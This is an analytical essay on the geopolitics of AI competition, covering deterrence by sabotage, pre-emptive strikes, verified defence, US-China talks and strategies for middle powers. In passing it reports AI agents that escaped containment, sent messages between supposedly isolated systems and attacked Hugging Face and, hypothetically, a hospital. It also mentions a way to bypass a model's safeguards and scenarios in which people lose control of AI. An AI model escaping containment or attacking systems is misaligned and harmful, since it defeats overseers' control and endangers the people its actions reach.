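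Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences get worse as AI improves. Sarah Kreps, who worries more about a long period of uncertainty, argues that a faster and more open race could be safer. But countries in a race usually hide their progress, so they are likely to get the speed without the openness. OpenAI's failure to contain its agents in July also supports Brundage's argument.

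### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt, a strategy they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then secretly tamper with its training runs or attack the data centre's power supply. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre. They also recommend building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that people might not keep control of a far more capable superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

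Sabotage can only deter a rival if it is likely to work. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of noticing a rival's bid in time and a 50% chance of then stopping it. Sabotage would stop the bid only 30% of the time, and the rival might be able to try again a few months later. Once the rival has trained its model, it can send copies to other data centres, and the saboteur would have to find them all.

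Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, disputed the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, but a saboteur has to act beforehand, guessing what a rival's software will soon be able to do. Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, thinks the easiest things to observe, such as chips and data centres, are poor guides to progress. DeepSeek's success with relatively few chips supports his view.

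False alarms would be a serious danger because they would put pressure on leaders to attack a rival that had done nothing unusual. If each of two states has an independent 5% chance every year of wrongly deciding that the other is about to break away, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within ten years.

### Striking before it is too late

A state that expects to lose the race might go far beyond sabotage. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. A rival's leaders could panic if they thought an AI was about to destroy their nuclear weapons, even if Fearon is right that no AI could do so reliably.

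Suppose these leaders think they have a 20% chance of keeping their country independent if they wait and a 30% chance if they attack now. If independence is all they care about, they will attack, even though they expect to fail.

Mueller describes three ways to prevent such an attack. The leading state can protect or hide its data centres, which might cut the attacker's chance of success from 30% to 15%. It can threaten retaliation, but that may not deter leaders who think they are about to lose everything, and a cyberattack or an assassination can be hard to trace. Or it can reassure those leaders through openness or shared technology. If that raised their estimate of their chances from 20% to 60%, they would have much less reason to attack.

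Reassurance looks the most promising of these, but it conflicts with racing. A Chinese leader who can't buy the best chips and hears that the winner of the AI race wins everything has little reason to expect good treatment if China loses.

### Military restraint

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue for a different response in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. They think nuclear weapons and a favourable position already make the United States secure, so a strong Chinese AI industry doesn't threaten its existence. They would reduce military commitments abroad and concentrate on the economy. They favour light regulation that doesn't slow AI down, and investment in computing, energy and supply chains at home.

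This strategy requires good relations with many other countries. China controls 98% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, and processes 90% of the world's rare earths. Firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands have skills that American companies can't quickly replace. Lonergan and Jensen would therefore rely less on tariffs and export bans. They also hope drones can replace some soldiers, which would let the United States spend less on defence without losing fighting power.

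This argument is weakest on Taiwan. Lonergan and Jensen want the United States to keep buying Taiwanese chips, but they don't explain who would protect the factories if American forces did less in the region. China might also see no restraint if America reduced its overseas commitments while building drones and data centres as fast as it could.

Trump's deregulation of AI and energy fits their advice, but his military operations, restrictive trade and immigration policies, and threats to university research do not. He is also expanding military AI. In September 2026 his secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd.

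### Agreeing on the pace of frontier AI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Some politicians want to go further, including the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports. Trump says he is open to reasonable rules but not to any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

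An agreement on pace would have to specify what it limits. Computing power is the easiest thing to count, but if training efficiency keeps tripling each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a fixed cap on computing allows nine times as much effective training after two years. To keep effective training constant, governments would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year.

They could regulate the release of models instead. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the United States and China next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Compliance would be easier to check because releases are public. But the rules wouldn't cover models that companies or armies keep for themselves, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation.

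The White House accord on superintelligence, which Trump signed in September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, covers oversight but does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, the companies are to announce how they will introduce technical controls that keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter. They also promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and each aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

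The accord is voluntary, and the companies choose their own auditors. Good auditors might still have noticed that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents could exchange messages. But a company that passes every audit can develop AI as fast as it likes.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to work faster on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The incident channel could prevent some false alarms. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington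 could quickly tell Beijing it had not ordered the attack.

Before the next summit, Bessent said the talks were also meant to share good ways of testing advanced models and to keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump then announced they had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI but said they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant.

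Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI must not carry out major military actions autonomously. According to VOA, no written statement from the summit contains this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers many more decisions but is much vaguer.

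TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. An officer who approves 500 targets in an hour has about seven seconds for each, which leaves hardly any time for judgment.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that officials scheduled the next round of the US-China AI dialogue for 27 November. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while Trump opposes what he calls globalist regulation.

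Nuclear diplomacy has gone no further. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Xi also proposed a mechanism for the three powers to communicate in a crisis.

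### A late turn to verified defence

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler calls it unrealistic to ask governments to stop competing now. He wants them to prepare plans for a world in which each side can defend itself and check what the other is building. They would turn to those plans late in the race, once AI had made the danger obvious and the defences possible. In the meantime, analysts would study the technology and experts from rival countries would meet unofficially, so that leaders had plans to draw on when they needed them.

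His goal is defensive stability, and he bases it on the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 analysis of the security dilemma. Jervis asked whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The answers give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Most dangerous: every build-up looks threatening, and striking first pays | States still alarm one another, but both can be safe |
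| **Weapons look different** | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggression still pays | Most stable: each can protect itself without threatening the other |

Drexler wants AI to move the great powers from the top left to the bottom right. That requires more than better defences. When the United States announced its Golden Dome missile defence project in 2025, China and Russia called it destabilising. A country that can stop most incoming missiles may feel safer about attacking first, because it would face retaliation only from the missiles that survived its attack.

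Drexler also thinks defence can have the advantage even when it costs more than attack, provided countries spend enough more on it. People usually miss this because they compare the two sides' technology and assume that both spend similar amounts. Suppose it takes $5 of defences to stop $1 of attacking drones. If each side spends $1 billion, attack has the advantage. But if two countries agree to keep only $1 billion of attack drones each, and each builds $10 billion of defences, both are safe. This safety comes from the limit on attack drones, so it lasts only as long as each country can check that the other is obeying it.

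### Showing one fact and hiding the rest

Compliance is difficult to check because military and civilian AI are so alike. In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone", where inspectors would have to see military and commercial secrets to detect cheating. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. But a watermark identifies only systems whose makers use it, and a government planning to cheat could give its army ordinary civilian models.

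Drexler's answer to the secrecy problem is structured transparency, which means sharing an agreed fact with an agreed party and keeping everything else hidden. Inspectors did something like this under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, but a factory at Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors spent 13 years outside the factory gates, where they checked vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile and X-rayed part of the missile canisters that came out. They could tell which missile was inside without touring the factory or learning how its engineers worked. Soviet inspectors also monitored a factory in Utah.

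In a modern version, two countries might allow factories to make drones that intercept other drones nearby but ban those that can fly 500 kilometres. A sealed instrument at the factory gate could scan each drone's fuel tank and battery, then show only a green or red light. The factory's owner would need to trust that the instrument's software wasn't copying the design, and the inspectors would need to trust that nobody had programmed it always to show green. Inspections like this suit factories and large data centres much better than algorithms, because someone can carry a trained model out of the building on a few disks.

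### Why the defences come last

This need for trustworthy instruments explains part of the order in which Drexler expects the capabilities to arrive. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he gives these reasons:

- Secure software comes first because AI is already improving quickly at coding and proving theorems.
- Selective transparency comes next because inspections depend on software that both sides can trust.
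- Large-scale production takes longer because manufacturing systems are harder to develop than software or networks of sensors.
- Rapid deployment and adaptation follow because nobody can install or improve equipment that no factory has made.
- Large-scale, verifiable defence comes last because it needs all the others.

Drexler thinks rapid progress could shorten the whole sequence without changing the order. But the link between the second and third items is weaker than the others. Factories can make weapons without inspectors, and attackers don't need transparency, so production could come first if governments neglected verification. By his own reasoning, states could therefore mass-produce attack drones before they had a verified defence against them.

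A quick transition would also leave diplomats little time. The United States and the Soviet Union took six years, with a long interruption, to negotiate the missile treaty that put inspectors at Votkinsk. Drexler thinks a transition to defence might take years but could happen in months. The possibility of such a short transition is his best argument for preparing plans now, because a government can test inspection equipment and draft a treaty long before it is willing to sign one.

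Governments would also have to install the defences in matching steps. If one country finished its defences a year before its rival, the rival might strike during that year because it feared it would soon be unable to retaliate.

### Factories that can build either

Factories that can quickly build defences could build attack weapons just as quickly, and the faster a country can switch, the less warning its rivals get. Thomas Schelling described a similar problem in 1962. He argued that countries that had given up all their weapons would still know how to make them, so a crisis could become a race to rearm. Applying his argument to Drexler's factories is an inference, but it follows from the meaning of general implementation capacity.

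A simple model shows when this would be fatal. Suppose that two countries have equal factories and no attack weapons. One secretly turns all its production over to attack drones, and the other notices and starts building more defences after *L* weeks. The defender already has defences worth *S* weeks of full production, and each dollar of attack takes *r* dollars of defence to stop. If *r* is 1 or less, the defender stays safe as long as

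*S > r × L*

If *r* is above 1, the attacker eventually wins, because the defender can't keep up even after it responds. With defences worth 20 weeks of production and a response after 8 weeks, the results are:

| Cost of stopping $1 of attack | When the attacker overwhelms the defences |
|---|---|
| $0.50 | Never |
| $1 | Never |
| $2 | After 12 weeks |
| $5 | After 4 weeks |

In the Red Sea, a missile cost at least 40 times as much as the drone it shot down. At those prices, the defences would last half a week, so Drexler's plan depends on much cheaper defences.

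Faster factories don't change these results if the defences have grown with them. But if both countries' factories become ten times faster before anyone adds to the defences, the existing stock equals only 2 weeks of production. Even at equal costs, the attacker then overwhelms it after 2 weeks, long before the defender responds. If capacity keeps doubling every year, the defences have to double every year to keep up. The most dangerous time is therefore when production is growing fastest, which is also when Drexler expects governments to make the turn.

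Drexler replies that massive defences and verification together could prevent anyone from deploying new offensive systems. The model partly supports this. If inspectors inside the factories let the defender respond within one week instead of eight, even a stock worth two weeks of production is enough at equal costs. But the inspectors would have to watch the production lines and the software that runs them, because counting finished weapons would be too slow.

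They would also need to know what a weapon can do. Russia has fired S-300 air-defence missiles at ground targets in Ukraine, and a drone that rams other drones could probably ram a transformer. Designers could make defensive weapons harder to convert, for example by giving them short ranges or fixing them to the ground. These limits would help most between countries separated by an ocean, but Taiwan is close enough to China that even fairly short-range weapons could threaten it.

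### Warnings and threats

One government might want verified defence while the other still hopes to win. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler suggests that the first press the second to accept an arrangement that would benefit both. The first government wouldn't demand territory or submission, and it could expect support from some officials on the other side who already wanted a safer policy. Arms companies and the military would keep their work, because they would build the defences.

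He borrows Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. A threat is a promise to punish someone even though carrying it out would hurt the side that made it, so the other side may not believe it. For example, a country that promises to start a nuclear war over an ally might prefer to break that promise when the time comes. A warning is a statement of what you would do anyway, in your own interest, such as "If you invade us, we will fight."

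For example, Washington could warn Beijing that the United States will keep building weapons as long as it can't see what Chinese factories are making. The warning would be credible because any cautious government would do the same, and Drexler thinks it would be less provocative than a threat. But Beijing would see the same weapons either way, and a country planning to attack could give the same explanation.

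Drexler adds that a country may be revealing hostile intentions if it rejects mutual security despite understanding that the arrangement would work. This is only weak evidence, because peaceful governments have secrets too. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing wants to dominate it. If a hostile China would refuse inspections 90% of the time and a peaceful one 40% of the time, a refusal should raise Washington's estimate to 49%, so treating it as proof of hostility would be wrong about half the time.

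An offer might work better than a warning. So far Washington has kept competition and cooperation separate, and Bessent said the agreement on human control had "nothing to do with competition". To follow Drexler's advice, Washington would have to connect them, perhaps by offering to relax some chip controls in return for inspections of Chinese drone factories. China would probably ask to inspect American factories too, and the offer would be much more credible if Washington had already agreed to that.

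## What states without frontier AI can choose to do

Most governments have no frontier AI to race with or bargain over. In the Asterisk essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht writes that 193 countries have no frontier developer to tax or regulate. He thinks these countries have more to fear from AI than the Americans who worry about losing their jobs to it.

Leicht assumes that AI keeps improving at least as fast as it does now, that American developers collect most of the profits, and that wealth and power go to whoever uses the best AI. Under these assumptions, an American who loses her job can still vote for a government that taxes the developers. But if American firms use AI to take a Portuguese exporter's customers, Portugal has to support the exporter's staff from a shrinking tax base.

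American developers also have reasons to serve Americans first. Computing power is scarce, someone abroad might misuse a model, and competitors can train a cheap imitation on its answers. Leicht writes that by late May 2026, a few American firms had used the most capable model for two months before anyone else could.

The argument depends most on Leicht's claim that the frontier keeps a lasting advantage over followers only months behind, because two months would hardly matter if slightly older AI were nearly as good. Leicht argues that followers can't afford the ever larger computers that training requires, and that no fixed level of ability is good enough in a contest between AI systems.

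The first reason is still a forecast, since the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the frontier when Epoch AI measured the gap. The second is sound but covers only some kinds of work. A hospital in Lisbon can schedule operations with last year's model, whatever hospitals in Boston use. But it may need a model as good as an attacker's to find the security flaws in its software before the attacker does. How far a country falls behind depends on how much of its economy is like the security example, where the model it needs depends on what its rivals have.

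Leicht calls the result a periphery because people there could still live well. Suppose a country with 4% of world output grows by 3% a year for 20 years while everyone else grows by 10%. Its people become 80% richer, but its share of world output falls to about 1.1%, and it loses most of what it can offer other countries or threaten them with.

He thinks governments are most likely to end up there by trying to protect themselves. If a country shuts out American AI, its manufacturers have to use worse tools and then need protection too. South Korea and Taiwan once sheltered their industries and later returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time.

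### Buying access

The obvious alternative is to pay for the best models, as most of the world does now. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would have to switch both models off for every customer. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

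Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department warned it could reimpose the restrictions, and that some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch".

The damage was limited because Anthropic's older models stayed available. The US government seems to have been worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, so it probably wasn't trying to pressure allies. But those allies lost access anyway. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known time the US used export controls against a particular frontier model.

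Leicht suggests that countries offer land, electricity or money for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier AI. This would make them harder to cut off, because the United States would lose working computers if it broke the deal. The United Arab Emirates is doing something similar in Abu Dhabi, where the local company G42 is building a one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI and its partners.

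That gives the host some protection, but the developer has more leverage. The host could seize the building, but the developer could withhold the next model, leaving the host with chips and nothing new to run on them. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that many middle-income countries could get stuck in such lower-value roles.

### Running open-weight models at home

A country can download a model and run it on its own computers, where nobody else can switch it off. In late 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Earlier versions had used models from Meta and Google. The Qwen version has about 32 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes when stored at four bits each and fit on a good laptop. At the same precision, a model with a trillion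 parameters would take up 500 gigabytes and need a server with several expensive chips. A government would need many such servers to serve millions of people.

This option would gradually lose value if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, as Leicht thinks they have begun to do. The downloaded copies would keep working but fall further behind every month. In September, though, Brookings still described near-frontier Chinese models as available at very low cost. Some buyers may also refuse to put Chinese software in charge of a power grid at any price.

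A country can train its own models instead. South Korea pays several groups of companies to compete at this. Epoch AI's list of notable models includes eight South Korean models from 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, and four from the first half of 2026. Korean models still aren't as good as the best American or Chinese ones.

Either way, the computers usually contain American chips. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If the US government stopped further sales, Noetra could keep using the chips it had but couldn't expand.

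### Pooling money and computers

On 30 July 2026 the European Union invited companies to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres for training and running models. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. That is about 22 times as many as Noetra plans. Eighteen member states have agreed to buy computing time together.

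The planned investment is €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from public budgets. At current exchange rates, the €30 billion is about a twentieth of what five American technology companies may spend in 2026, and the European money would be spread over several years.

Nobody had applied to the EU's call for AI gigafactory consortia by 22 October, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). The Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the official notice from the EU's supercomputing body, also lists a second deadline of 4 February 2027.

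Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* gives some of the reasons for the standstill, citing people involved in the applications. Only €1 billion of the €5 billion promised from the EU's own budget is available so far, and the rest depends on a budget that governments haven't agreed. Public money is supposed to cover 34% of the cost of the chips, but none of a site's other costs. If chips made up 60% of the total cost, public money would cover about 20% of it.

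Companies also doubt that they will find customers. The rules reserve half of each site for training models, but industry experts put training at only about 30% of demand. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and customers use all 50,000 reserved for running models. At that ratio, training would need only about 21,000 of the other 50,000, leaving more than a quarter of the site idle.

A larger group of countries might do better. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share the costs of large training runs, data and testing, while each country keeps control of its own applications. The three have complementary strengths, but Brookings estimates that a serious effort would cost several hundred billion dollars. European governments already argue about which country will host the computers and get the jobs.

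Washington might also object. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling governments that they couldn't join the Pax Silica partnership and also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. Its immediate target was a Chinese organisation, but the wording could cover a project shared by Tokyo, Seoul and Brussels. Reuters couldn't establish whether officials would send the letter.

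### Holding something the leaders need

Some countries make things that every AI developer needs. The Netherlands has ASML, which had sales of over €30 billion in 2025 and has no competitor in its most advanced machines. Taiwan has TSMC, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory used with AI chips.

How quickly a refusal to supply took effect would depend on the product. If South Korea withheld memory, companies could finish few new AI chips once their stocks ran out. Data centres would keep running if Taiwan withheld chips, but they would stop growing. A Dutch refusal to sell new lithography machines would have its main effect years later, because factories could keep making chips with their existing machines, at least while someone maintained them.

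How much influence this gives a country is uncertain, and *Challenges to Chokepoints* notes that nobody has tested it empirically. The Dutch example isn't encouraging. Between 2022 and 2024, the United States negotiated with the Netherlands over limits on ASML's sales of older machines to China, and the Dutch government agreed to restrict them. The Dutch had security concerns of their own, but the country with the monopoly still gave up sales at the leader's request. American rules also cover some foreign equipment that uses American technology, which further limits whom ASML can sell to.

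So far, the suppliers have mostly used their position to side with the United States. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including South Korea and Japan, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the Netherlands was expected to sign the following week.

A supplier that carries out a threat to restrict exports also gives its customers a reason to make the product themselves. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge University, describes how South Korea responded to Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chip-making chemicals by developing its own producers. Lithography machines are far harder to copy than chemicals, but AI that is good at engineering would make copying them easier.

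If the advantage will fade, the best time to bargain is before the race is decided. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* argues that democracies such as Japan and the Netherlands should exploit the United States' need for their help to beat China. Taiwan and South Korea would have to bargain carefully because they rely on American help against an attack.

### Adopting AI faster than its makers

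A country could instead let others build AI and concentrate on using it, a strategy that Ding's theory of diffusion supports. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in this direction. In the second half of 2025, 64% of its working-age people used generative AI, compared with about 28% in the United States, according to the Microsoft report that ranked the United States 24th. According to CFR, the Emirates and Singapore both invested early in fast internet connections and digital training.

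Large European economies have further to go in adopting AI. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, 27% didn't use AI at all and only 7% used it significantly. Firms most often blamed a lack of skills. Leicht recommends a labour market like Denmark's, where employers can dismiss people fairly easily but the state retrains them and pays them generous temporary benefits. That would let firms reorganise around AI without impoverishing the people who lose their jobs.

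Fast adoption makes a country richer only if people use AI productively, which the share of people using it doesn't measure. Fast adoption also means that losing access does more harm. On 12 June, a company that occasionally asked Fable 5 for advice could switch to another model, but one that had built its whole order system around Fable 5 faced much more disruption. A country can reduce this risk by keeping an open-weight model ready as a fallback and periodically testing that its hospitals and tax offices can run on it.

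### Charging for entry to the market

The European Union has about 450 million fairly rich consumers and can set conditions for selling to them. Its AI Act lets it fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code that shows developers one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, so Europe has some influence over companies it doesn't own.

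Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A few months earlier, it had released its Llama 4 models under a licence that barred companies based in the EU from using their image-handling features directly. A developer can respond to a rule by withholding its product, which then hurts European firms more than it hurts the developer.

The threat to close a market is also weaker when computing power is scarce. Suppose Europeans pay a developer $10 billion a year and the developer could sell the same computing time elsewhere for $9 billion. Losing Europe would cost it only $1 billion a year, so it would leave rather than follow rules that cost more than that. If the developer had idle chips, losing Europe would cost it nearly $10 billion a year.

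Brookings calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management" and recommends that governments use their purchasing power instead. Europe, Japan and South Korea could agree to buy AI for hospitals, railways and power grids from suppliers subject to their own laws. This would give new companies reliable customers and data from real operations. But if governments extended this preference to all office software, they would start the protectionist spiral that Leicht describes. Washington could also retaliate with tariffs or chip licences.

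### Betting on a superpower

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a scenario study, is more pessimistic than Leicht about all these options. It assumes that no international agreement stops the development of dangerous AI, and that AI eventually automates the main bottlenecks in AI research. In this scenario, the country whose AI is best at that research then gets steadily further ahead. The superpowers race until one dominates the world, one that is losing attacks while it still can, or people lose control of AI.

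Middle powers can neither compete in this race nor stop it alone. According to the study, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers by withholding supplies, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a handful of years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but it would struggle to define exactly what would trigger an attack and couldn't carry out the threat in small steps.

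The remaining option is to ally with one superpower and hope it wins, which the researchers call "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower must also avoid a major war, keep control of its AI and respect its ally's independence when nobody can force it to.

A neutral country would suffer from a war or an escaped AI too, so these dangers aren't reasons to stay neutral. The choice depends on how the winner would treat its allies, neutral countries and its rival's allies. Suppose the two superpowers are equally likely to win, and the winner would respect an ally's independence 60% of the time, a neutral country's 40% and its rival's ally's 20%. Allying with either superpower then gives a country a 40% chance of staying independent, the same as neutrality. Alliance becomes the better choice if the country's ally is more likely to win, or if the other superpower would treat that ally's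 partners no worse than neutral countries after winning.

The study relies heavily on its claim that one factor, access to AI capabilities, decides nearly everything. If factories, permits and slow adoption also hold back the leader, countries that make machines and medicines will matter for longer. The researchers find the future harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research. They warn that even then, foreign companies could automate much of a middle power's economy and leave its government with less influence.

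Their finding applies to countries acting alone. A follow-up paper, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, proposes that middle powers sign a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence without waiting for the superpowers to join. Together, the makers of lithography machines, chips and memory could slow both superpowers more than any one of them could alone, but each would be under enormous pressure to stop cooperating.

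### Whether poorer countries gain most

Poorer countries have fewer of these options, but they may need frontier AI less. A rural clinic with no specialist can gain more from a mediocre model than a teaching hospital can from an excellent one. The people who have the least capacity now should benefit most if it becomes cheap and easy to copy.

There is some evidence for this from Kenya. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, published a study of 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with an AI assistant that warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. But patients in the two groups didn't report significantly different recoveries, and OpenAI helped run the study.

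AI doesn't automatically help the people who are furthest behind. In another Kenyan experiment, researchers gave small business owners an AI adviser they could consult by text message. On average it made no difference. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, partly because they asked for help with harder problems.

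Richer countries also use AI much more. Microsoft estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the "Global North" used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the "Global South", up from 22.9% and 13.1% six months earlier. Use grew by about 8% in both groups, so the poorer one wasn't catching up. The Anthropic Economic Index for September 2025 found that India used Claude about a quarter as much as expected for its working-age population, and Nigeria about a fifth. The index covers only one company's product, and many people in poorer countries probably use free or Chinese models. But only about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet at all, compared with more than nine in ten in rich ones.

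People who never use AI could still benefit if it makes medicines, solar panels or water pumps cheaper, but they could also lose work to it. About 1.8 million people in the Philippines answer calls and process paperwork for foreign companies, and the same models that give Filipino clinics better advice could take over those jobs.
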